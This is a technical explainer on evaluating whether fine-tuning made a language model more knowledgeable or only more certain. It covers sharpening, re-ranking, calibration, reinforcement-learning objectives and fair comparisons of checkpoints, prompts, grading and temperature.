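# How to tell whether fine-tuning made a language model more knowledgeable or only more certain

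## How a language model answers, and what fine-tuning changes

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining that produces the base model. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller, chosen material so that it answers questions, follows instructions and works through problems in mathematics or code. All of this further training is collectively called post-training. A fine-tuned model usually scores higher than its base model on tests of fact and reasoning. The improvement may come from knowledge that the base model lacked or could not draw on, or only from giving the base model's most frequent answers more often. Telling which requires knowing how a model produces an answer and what each kind of training optimises.

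### From tokens to answers

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the steps, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out. For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a question $x$:

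$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

A language model usually chooses its words partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers, or the same answer in different words. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are three strings with three probabilities, but for most purposes they are one answer. To count such strings together, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, draw 50 responses to each question, reduce each to a short standard form (using a second language model for factual questions) and count the results. If 30 of the 50 reduce to Paris, 15 to Rome and 5 to Berlin, the estimated answer distribution is 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The estimate is rough for rare answers, since 50 draws will miss an answer with a 1 per cent probability about six times in ten.

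Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so the answer distribution has to cover all the chains the model might have written. The probability of the final answer tokens after a single chain can't replace that distribution. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried using this probability to measure confidence and found it inflated, because the reasoning has typically settled the answer before those tokens arrive. A model can assign nearly all its probability to "117" at the end of one chain and to "94" at the end of the next.

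### Temperature and entropy

Whoever runs a model can make its draws more or less adventurous without any training. The usual control is temperature, $T$, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they again sum to one:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities are unchanged. As $T$ grows, the options approach equal probability, and as $T$ approaches zero, the top option's probability approaches 1. Always taking the most probable next token is called greedy decoding, and in principle it makes a model's output repeatable. Temperature never changes the order of the options. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that among all linear adjustments of a model's scores, only temperature leaves every top prediction unchanged.

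Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally likely (1.58 bits for three options). If each of the three cities above were a single token, temperature would change their probabilities as follows.

| Temperature | Paris | Rome | Berlin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
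| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.50 |

Lowering the temperature can make longer answers more random. Software applies temperature to one token at a time, because rescaling the probabilities of whole answers would require summing over every possible text, and the two procedures give different results. Mattei and Loureiro show how much the results can differ with a two-token model. The first token is almost a coin toss, 51 to 49. The second is also almost a coin toss if it follows the slightly likelier first token, but is 99 per cent settled if it follows the other. Lowering the temperature makes the likelier first token more frequent, so more draws reach the undecided second token, and over part of the temperature range the entropy of the whole text rises. Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable answer, because an answer's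 total probability is a sum over many wordings and greedy decoding follows only one of them.

### What each stage of training optimises

Pretraining minimises log loss (also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood). For each token of the training text, the loss is

$$-\log P(\text{the token that actually came next})$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 when the model gives the right token a probability of 1. The loss rises to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and to 4.6 at a probability of 0.01.

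Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on prompts paired with good responses, and counts only the response tokens. Its first effect is on the form of the output. In an example from Lambert, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, while a fine-tuned model replies that it is Paris. In another of his examples, Llama 3.1 405B Base completes a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006 with George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of that model, names Bush and stops after his dates in office. The fact was already in the model before post-training, but a strict marking script might still fail the base model's response and pass Tülu 3's.

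Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole responses. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score $r$ such that the difference between two scores predicts which one people prefer. The language model then trains to earn a high score without moving too far from a reference copy of itself, usually the checkpoint at which this stage began:

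$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference copy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. In the exact solution, each response's new probability is its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If one response scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and by a factor of about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A response that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows how easily a modest preference can become near-certainty.

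Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It takes the pairs directly and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. There is a logarithm here too, but it scores the prediction of which response the rater preferred, which is a different matter from how probable each response ought to be. Only the gap between the two counts. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both can fall, so long as that of the rejected one falls further, and the freed probability may go to responses that nobody rated.

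Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final number matches or the program passes its tests. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The model produces several attempts at each problem, and training raises the probability of those that passed. If all the attempts pass or all fail, they get the same reward and the problem contributes nothing to training. According to Lambert, this is why many developers keep only problems that the model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. Many also drop the divergence penalty, which would otherwise limit how far the model moves from its starting point.

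A finished model has commonly been through several of these stages. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the sequence for the reasoning variant of Olmo 3, a family of open models, as pretraining, two further rounds of text training, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and then RLVR. Comparing the final model with the base model would measure the combined effect of the last three stages. Measuring the effect of RLVR alone requires comparing the final model with the checkpoint that came out of DPO. A base model's training data can also include test-like material. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an inventory of the training data for the predecessor, OLMo 2, which lists instruction data and curated mathematics late in text training, including problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that is also a standard test.

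### Accurate probabilities and best answers

The division that matters most for an evaluator runs between log loss and reward. Take a class of questions that a model cannot tell apart, on which answer A is right 70 per cent of the time and answer B the other 30. Let the model put probability $q$ on A and the rest on B. Its expected log loss is

$$-0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log (1-q)$$

which is lowest at exactly $q = 0.7$. There it comes to 0.61; at $q = 0.99$ it has more than doubled, to 1.39. A scoring rule with this property, that nothing beats reporting the true probability, is a proper scoring rule. Log loss is one. The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is another.

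If the same model is instead rewarded 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, which increases linearly up to $q = 1$. The accurate 70–30 split earns 0.58, while putting all the probability on A earns 0.70. Damani and colleagues point out that such a reward also treats a lucky guess like a well-founded answer and an admission of ignorance like a mistake. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) observes that maximising expected reward can leave a model with most of its probability on a single output, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) concludes that we should expect overconfidence from a right-or-wrong reward. The divergence penalty in RLHF limits this shift by keeping the model close to the starting model's probabilities, whether or not those were accurate.

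The problem comes from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence along with its answer, and they subtract the Brier score of that confidence from the usual reward. They prove that the best policy is then to give the answer most likely to be right and state its actual chance of being right. Most training for reasoning doesn't include this penalty.

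Log loss rewards accurate prediction of text, so if the text repeats an error, a model that predicts it well will repeat the error too. Networks trained on log loss can also become overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro mention overfitting, the memorising of a limited training set, as the classical explanation, though they think the full story is more complicated. Overfitting is a concern when a fine-tuning set is small.

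### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. Confidence can be measured as the share of repeated samples that give the most common answer, or as a figure the model generates as text, and these two measures can differ.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why log loss should produce calibration of the first kind, even though training doesn't target it directly. If a model is right only 60 per cent of the time when its top answer holds 70 per cent of the probability, moving a little probability off the top answer on just those questions would lower the loss. Long training on log loss should find such a simple improvement. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They assume that pretraining finds all such improvements,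 and support this with partial proofs and experiments. The argument also requires that the network can, in effect, predict its own spread of answers before it writes the first word, which is plausible for questions about capital cities but much less so for a long calculation. The argument applies to supervised fine-tuning as well as pretraining. It gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, and post-trained models are often overconfident.

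The standard summary figure is expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the share of answers in its bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 90 per cent and it gets 45 (75 per cent) right. On the other 40 its confidence is 60 per cent and it gets 24 (60 per cent) right. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the share of questions, is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$. A model that got the same 69 questions right and gave 69 per cent confidence on every question would have an error of zero, but its confidence would be useless for picking out the right answers.

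### What a higher score leaves open

Most tests mark one answer per question as right or wrong and ignore the probabilities behind it. In the earlier example, A is right on 70 per cent of the questions. A model with an accurate 70–30 split that draws its answers at random from those probabilities gets 58 per cent right. If training makes it always say A, it gets 70 per cent, although it has learned nothing about which questions are the exceptions. A model that had learned to recognise some of the exceptions could show the same 12-point gain. Under greedy decoding, the model that always says A would have scored 70 per cent both before and after its training.

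Greater certainty also does not reliably raise a model's score. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 100 mathematics prompts each, rewarding answers at random whether or not they were correct. In an OLMo 3 model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, entropy fell slightly and accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 86 per cent to about 32. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already leaned strongly towards mathematics, the same training raised accuracy on two sets of competition problems. Clay and colleagues attribute both results to the training making each model more likely to write what it already tended to write. An evaluator who saw only Qwen's scores before and after training could easily mistake the improvement for learning.

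## Three changes that can raise a score

When a model's accuracy goes up after fine-tuning, its answer distributions have usually changed in one or more of three ways. Sharpening makes the model give its most probable answers more often. Re-ranking makes correct answers more probable than wrong ones that used to rank above them. New knowledge lets the model give correct answers that the starting model (the checkpoint before fine-tuning) could not have produced in any realistic number of attempts.

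Sharpening has an exact form. Raise each answer's probability to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1, then rescale:

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

This is equivalent to applying a temperature of $1/\alpha$ to whole answers. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that this raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 3$, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes eight times as probable, and the order of the answers stays the same.

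*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) shows that lowering the temperature token by token can favour a different answer from sharpening whole answers. Suppose one opening word leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to two answers with probability 0.3 each. Sharpening whole answers with $\alpha = 3$ raises the 0.4 answer to 54 per cent. A token temperature of one third instead boosts the more common opening word, so the 0.4 answer drops to 23 per cent and the other two rise to 39 per cent each. A low token temperature can therefore change the ranking of whole answers. Sharpening complete chains of reasoning can too, since an answer reached by one probable chain may overtake an answer reached by many improbable ones.

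Researchers also use the word "sharpening" more loosely. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) apply it to any process that makes a model favour responses that score higher on some measure of the model's own certainty. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) test the sharpening hypothesis that training amplifies a few well-rewarded behaviours already in the base model, a definition that would include re-ranking. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) concludes that sharpening dominates reinforcement learning, using the word mainly for the loss of variety over repeated attempts. So a claim that reinforcement learning "only sharpens" a model may mean only that it adds nothing new.

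### A worked example

A hypothetical model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible answers on every question. It is calibrated, so the correct answer is its first choice on 50 per cent of questions, its second on 30 per cent and its third on 20 per cent. One round of training sharpens the probabilities with $\alpha = 3$. A different round leaves the three probabilities unchanged but ranks the correct answer higher on some questions, so that it now comes first on 70 per cent of all questions, second on 20 per cent and third on 10 per cent.

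| | Starting model | Sharpened | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the three answers | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.78, 0.17, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| Truth comes first, second, third | 50%, 30%, 20% | 50%, 30%, 20% | 70%, 20%, 10% |
| Accuracy of one sampled answer | 38% | 45% | 43% |
| Accuracy of the top answer (greedy) | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| Log loss | 1.03 | 1.26 | 0.89 |
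| pass@10 | 97% | 83% | 98% |

Entropy is in nats (natural-log units, each equal to 1.44 bits) so that it can be compared with log loss. The two are equal for a calibrated model. The last row, pass@10, is the share of questions for which at least one of ten sampled answers is correct.

An evaluator who looked only at sampled accuracy would wrongly pick the sharpened model, which leads by two points though it has learned nothing about any question. Its sampled accuracy can't exceed the 50 per cent that the starting model already scored under greedy decoding, however large $\alpha$ grows. Sharpening never lowers the sampled accuracy of a calibrated model, but it can lower that of a model whose top answers are mostly common misconceptions.

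Sharpening makes the other measures worse because it takes probability from answers that are sometimes right. When the third answer is the true one, ten draws include it 89 per cent of the time from the starting model but only 40 per cent from the sharpened model. Across all questions, the starting model is already ahead with two draws (60 per cent to 59). With a hundred draws, both models find nearly every answer, so sharpening has made the less common answers less likely but has not removed them.

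Neither model is still calibrated after training. The sharpened model's top answer has a probability of 78 per cent and is right half the time, while the re-ranked model's has a probability of 50 per cent and is right 70 per cent of the time. A large calibration error therefore doesn't rule out learning, and it matters whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

### What training on a reward can do

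KL-regularised reinforcement learning, the kind with a divergence penalty that RLHF uses, also reweights the answers a model already has, but by reward rather than by how common they are. In symbols, its exact solution is

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof is short. For any model $\pi$, the training objective equals

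$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest exactly when $\pi = p^*$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

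Sharpening is the special case in which the reward is the model's own log-probability. The formula then gives $p \cdot e^{(\log p)/\beta} = p^{\,1+1/\beta}$, so $\beta = 0.5$ corresponds to $\alpha = 3$ in the example. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) gives an optimum that combines both changes, proportional to $p^\alpha e^{r/\beta}$.

With a reward for correctness, the order of the answers can change. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, compare two answers $a$ and $b$:

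$$\log \frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \log \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}$$

Suppose a wrong answer starts with probability 0.5 and the correct one with 0.001. The wrong answer is 500 times as likely, and the natural logarithm of 500 is 6.2. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, any $\beta$ below 1/6.2, or about 0.16, makes the correct answer more likely than the wrong one. If all the other answers are wrong too, $\beta = 0.1$ raises the correct answer's probability from 0.001 to about 0.96. Li and Liu use the formula to explain why reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour so abruptly.

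This calculation treats each question separately, as if the model could always distinguish one from another. Suppose the model in the worked example can't distinguish the questions on which its top answer is right from the others. Then the average reward for each answer is the share of questions on which it is right: 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\beta = 0.2$, the formula gives new probabilities of 0.76, 0.17 and 0.07, almost the same as sharpening gave. Rewarding a calibrated model for correctness re-ranks its answers only where something in the questions distinguishes those on which its top answer is wrong, or where the model memorises the training questions.

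*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to a right-or-wrong reward on a single question. The probability of every correct response is multiplied by the same factor, which is never less than 1, so ideal training can't lower pass@k for any number of attempts $k$. Entropy can rise or fall. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 10 per cent and training multiplies the odds of that answer by nine, the probability rises to 50 per cent and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats. Real training departs from this ideal. Given up to 128 attempts per task, the base models that Oh and colleagues tested often solved more tasks than their post-trained versions.

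The formula can't raise an answer's probability from exactly zero, but this strict limit hardly ever applies. Wu and colleagues point out that the final step of a language model gives every token, and therefore every finite text, some positive probability. In practice, training is limited because it can reward only the responses it samples. Clay and colleagues showed this by rewarding models for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5 per cent of the time before training and 99.9 per cent after. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.5 per cent to only 10 per cent, and Qwen3-8B, which started at 0.00 per cent in 10,000 samples, stayed there.

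Partial credit can get training past this obstacle. Clay and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem, which it solved 3.9 per cent of the time. A right-or-wrong reward raised that to 10.2 per cent, while a reward for reaching any of five intermediate results raised it to 92.2 per cent. When they first trained the model away from the correct answer, its success rate stayed at zero under both rewards. They describe the jump to 92.2 per cent as learning a new behaviour, and they judged some of the solution paths to be new. But a model that succeeds 3.9 per cent of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 128 attempts. The model could already find the final answer before training, so the answer itself was not new knowledge.

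### Eliciting a capability and creating one

In a 2026 position paper, Li and Liu distinguish capability elicitation from capability creation. Both are defined by a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce within limits on sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours inside that set more reliable, while creation changes the set itself. Li and Liu argue that the label on the training method doesn't show which of these happened, so they object to treating supervised fine-tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery.

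They divide post-training into four regimes:

- In demonstration-covered elicitation, the model already behaves as wanted most of the time and training steadies it, as when it learns to keep to a format.
- In tail reweighting, the wanted behaviour is rare but turns up in repeated samples, and training makes it common.
- In barrier-crossing discovery, success depends on a run of improbable intermediate steps that ordinary sampling seldom gets through. Training then needs help from search, tools or credit for partial progress.
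- In the unsupported regime, the model gives the behaviour no usable probability at all, and only new information or a different learning process can supply it.

Sharpening belongs mostly to the first regime and re-ranking to the second. New knowledge begins somewhere in the third.

Li and Liu think tail reweighting is the regime people most easily mistake for creation, because it can produce very large gains on tests. It also distorts comparisons between methods. If reinforcement learning beats supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers, the reason may be that an automatic checker picked out the model's own rare successes. A fairer comparison would be with supervised fine-tuning on samples selected by the same checker. Supervised fine-tuning can also create capabilities if its examples contain something the model could not have produced. Li and Liu calculate the reward that would turn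 the base model's distribution $p_0$ into that of the examples, $\beta \log (p_{\mathrm{demo}}/p_0)$. This reward grows without limit as $p_0$ approaches zero, and they take this as the point at which the change can no longer be described as reweighting.

One objection is that reinforcement learning does create capabilities, especially in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easier than writing an exemplary solution. Li and Liu accept that it can help create them, but they credit the combination of reward with search, interaction or new information. The competition-problem experiment fits their account, since training with partial credit succeeded while training with only a right-or-wrong reward nearly failed. But this reply makes their position hard to refute, because they can always attribute a success to some added ingredient.

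A more practical difficulty is that accessible support has no fixed boundary. Li and Liu say that it depends on the model, the sampling method, the marking and the computing budget, and they give no single way to estimate it. Wu and colleagues come closer to measuring it by counting a question as accessible when the chance of a correct response exceeds a chosen threshold. Their starting model solved none of a set of dice puzzles with four attempts each, 48 per cent with 1,024 attempts and all of them with 8,192. Training that made those puzzles easy would look like creation to someone who stopped at four attempts and like elicitation to someone who went on to 8,192, so a claim of creation means little without the number of attempts. Even after 8,192 attempts with no success, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 1 in 2,700 (at 95 per cent confidence).

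### Whether re-ranking is a gain in knowledge

For users, re-ranking clearly does add knowledge. Most people ask a question once and read one answer, and the re-ranked model in the example gives a true top answer on 70 per cent of questions, up from 50. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge in language models, defines knowledge partly by how a model ranks plausible answers against each other. Log loss also falls from 1.03 to 0.89, which means the model's probabilities have become a better guide to the truth, an improvement that sharpening a calibrated model can't produce.

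The case against calling this new knowledge is that the model could already produce every one of those correct answers, so it stores no truths it didn't store before. Huang and colleagues argue similarly that training a model on its own output, without outside feedback, can't create information but can make "hidden knowledge" easier to get out. If a model names an obscure village correctly one time in five, the name must already be somewhere in its weights, so training the model to give the name every time doesn't add it.

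Whether training added knowledge depends largely on whether the model's occasional right answers were already knowledge or only guesses. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between 1912, 1913 and 1914 as the date of an event. Training that rewards 1913 would count as re-ranking, or as elicitation in Li and Liu's terms, yet most people would say that the model had learned the date. The information came from the checker, so the limit that Huang and colleagues describe doesn't apply. Yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions have the same problem, because any model will pick the right option given a few tries. The conclusion that training added no new knowledge is safest for answers that are hard to guess, such as an unusual surname or a long number.

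### What each change predicts

Sharpening, re-ranking and new knowledge each change the answer distribution in a different way, so comparing the model before and after training should give different results for each. The table assumes that the starting model was calibrated and that only one of the changes took place.

| Check | Sharpening | Re-ranking | New knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of top answers, under the same conditions | Unchanged | Rises | Rises |
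| Peakedness (entropy) | Falls | Can go either way | Can go either way |
| Calibration | Overconfident | Can err in either direction | Can err in either direction |
| Log loss after refitting the temperature | Back to its starting value | Still better | Still better |
| Many attempts per question | An early gain turns into a loss, which fades at very large numbers | The gain shrinks towards zero | The gain lasts at any affordable number |
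| Comparison with a control that only sharpens | No better | Better | Better |
| Facts kept out of training | Top answers no better | Better where the right answer was already among the candidates | Better only if the training implies the fact or teaches a skill for working it out |
| Evidence inside the model | Nothing new | Signs of the right answer may predate training | Signs of the right answer appear only after training |
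| Abstention | The commoner of answering and declining becomes commoner still | More right answers even when the model has to answer | The same, including where every earlier guess was wrong |

Top-answer accuracy can be used to separate sharpening from the other two changes, but not to separate re-ranking from new knowledge. Sampling many answers to each question can separate those two, provided the correct answers are hard to guess. A change in entropy is weak evidence on its own, since a model that has learned something may well become more certain as a result. Fine-tuning often mixes all three changes, and the mixture can differ between groups of questions, so an average over a whole test may obscure new knowledge on a few questions when the rest show only sharpening.

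## Setting up a fair comparison: checkpoints, prompts and temperature

Each of these checks compares a fine-tuned model with its starting model. Changing the prompt, grading script or temperature can shift either model's score by several points, even when its knowledge stays the same.

### The starting model

As with Olmo 3, the right comparison is with the checkpoint where the fine-tuning being tested began. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply this rule to RLVR in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their mathematics models went straight from pretraining to RLVR, so they compare each one with its base model. Developers of open coding and vision models usually start RLVR from an instruction-tuned model, because training a base model directly tends to be unstable. Yue and colleagues compare those models with the instruction-tuned model they started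 from.

One of the coding models, DeepCoder-14B, started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model already trained on reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. Such training, called distillation, can teach a model solutions it would not have found by itself, so the right baseline for DeepCoder is the distilled model rather than the original Qwen model.

The label "base" in a results table can refer to different kinds of checkpoint. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) uses "Base" for whatever checkpoint was fine-tuned, and most of these had already been through instruction tuning. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the label for Qwen3-4B-Base, which is an actual base model.

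The same fine-tuning procedure can produce different checkpoints depending on the random seed. Wang and colleagues ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning three times with different seeds, and the average of four coding scores ranged from 54.3 to 56.6 per cent, so a two-point gain from a single training run is weak evidence of improvement.

### Prompts, templates and worked examples

Chat models receive each question inside a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's message from the reply. A fine-tuned model has usually been trained on thousands of examples in one template, while its base model may have been trained on few or none. Using the same prompt for both can therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

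Evaluators often help a base model by putting a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). Yue and colleagues left these out because they might have changed how the base model reasoned. They gave both models the prompt from RLVR training or the test's default prompt. The base models often produced badly formatted or meaningless responses, although with enough attempts they also produced correct, well-formatted ones. Because this choice put the base models at a disadvantage, it strengthens the finding that they solve more problems than the RLVR models when both get many attempts. Conclusions from the first attempt are weaker, since part of the RLVR models' lead there may come from knowing the expected format.

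No single prompt is neutral, so an evaluator should test both models with a plain question, with the chat template, and with a few worked examples. The examples should come from outside the test and show the form of an answer without teaching a method. If the starting model matches the fine-tuned model's score once its prompt includes three well-formatted answers, fine-tuning probably taught little more than the format.

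A good standard for judging the results is whether the fine-tuned model does better with its worst prompt wording than the original does with its best, because then the choice of wording can't explain the improvement. Baldelli and colleagues fine-tuned 12 models to produce random numbers from a distribution described in the prompt, and the fine-tuned versions of all 12 met this standard. They reworded the prompt in three ways: with the parameters in a data format, with an irrelevant sentence about the weather at the start, and as a polite question. They then measured how far each model's next-token probabilities diverged from the correct ones. For the original Qwen3-4B, the divergence ranged from 3.8 to 6.3 depending on the wording. For its two fine-tuned versions, it stayed between 0.38 and 0.51.

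Wording seems to matter less for factual questions put to leading chat models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which published sources disagree, and gave full marks only for recalling every documented answer. Whether a question named its subject or described it through clues made an average difference of 0.65 percentage points across eight models, which is within chance variation.

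Reasoning mode made a much larger difference on the same questions. Turning reasoning on, or up from its lowest setting, raised the share of full-mark answers by 14.0 points for GPT-5.6-Sol and 12.9 for GPT-OSS-120B, but slightly lowered it for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. An evaluator who lets only the fine-tuned model reason at length could easily mistake the gain for new knowledge. The limit on response length matters too, because a low limit penalises whichever model writes more before it answers.

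### Grading

A gain in score can come from the grading script alone. Wang and colleagues tested SRP-SFT, a form of supervised fine-tuning that discourages the model from weakening its earlier preferences among tokens other than the training target. They graded the same models in two ways on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school word problems. Strict matching requires the answer in a set format, while flexible matching accepts a number found elsewhere in the response.

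| Model | Strict matching | Flexible matching |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.9% | 60.2% |
| After SRP-SFT | 58.8% | 59.9% |
| After EAFT, another fine-tuning method | 45.8% | 33.7% |

SRP-SFT appears to add seven points with strict matching but none with flexible matching, so the improvement was probably in formatting. Flexible matching can also produce the lower score, as the EAFT model's 12-point drop shows. A script that takes the last number in a response will pick the wrong one if the model keeps writing after its answer. When two scripts disagree, the evaluator needs to read some of the responses.

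Many evaluators now use a language model as the judge. Pan and colleagues had three graduate students grade responses from four leading models and found that their judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, agreed with the students 90 to 93 per cent of the time. It gave all four models full marks slightly too often, by 0.9 to 2.0 points. Errors of similar size largely cancel when models are compared, but a one-point difference between models could still come from the judge.

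All four were finished chat models, and a judge may be less reliable on a base model's output. Under the rubric, a response got no credit if it clearly endorsed a wrong answer as well as a right one. This could penalise a base model that keeps writing after its answer, as Llama 3.1 405B Base did. To prevent this, the evaluator can cut off both models' responses after the first complete answer, hide which model wrote them, and check a sample from each by hand.

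It also helps to report how often a model gives a readable answer separately from how often it is correct. Baldelli and colleagues report how often each model produced a valid number, and then how well the valid numbers fitted the requested distribution. For factual questions, the equivalent is to report the share of responses from which the script could extract an answer, and then accuracy on the questions where both models gave a readable answer, so that both accuracy figures cover the same questions.

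### Why equal temperatures can be unfair

A model's token probabilities are proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $z_i$ is its score for token $i$. Suppose fine-tuning did nothing except multiply every score by a constant $c$. Then

$$\frac{e^{c z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c z_j/T}} = \frac{e^{z_i/(T/c)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/(T/c)}}$$

so the fine-tuned model at temperature $T$ behaves exactly like the starting model at temperature $T/c$. If $c = 2$, running both models at temperature 1 amounts to comparing the starting model at 1 with the same model at 0.5.

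Real fine-tuning changes the scores less evenly, but the difference in sharpness can be large. Yue and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B and an RLVR-trained version of it on AMC23, a set of competition mathematics problems, both at a temperature of 0.6. The base model's output had an entropy of 0.47, and the RLVR model's had 0.22.

For example, a calibrated starting model might give probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three one-token answers. If fine-tuning just doubles all its logits, the model has learned nothing, but some comparisons still show a gain.

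| Comparison | Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding for both | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Temperature 1 for both | 46% | 53% | 7 points |
| Temperature 0.5 for both | 53% | 58% | 5 points |
| Best temperature for each (near zero) | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Matched entropy (1 for the starting model, 2 for the fine-tuned) | 46% | 46% | 0 points |

### Four ways to set the temperature

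**Greedy decoding** takes little compute, and sharpening doesn't change its one-token answers. However, it gives no information about the rest of the answer distribution, and some models work badly at low temperatures. In tests by Baldelli and colleagues, the original Llama-3.2-1B-it gave a valid number 53 per cent of the time at temperature 1 but only 8.5 per cent at 0.5.

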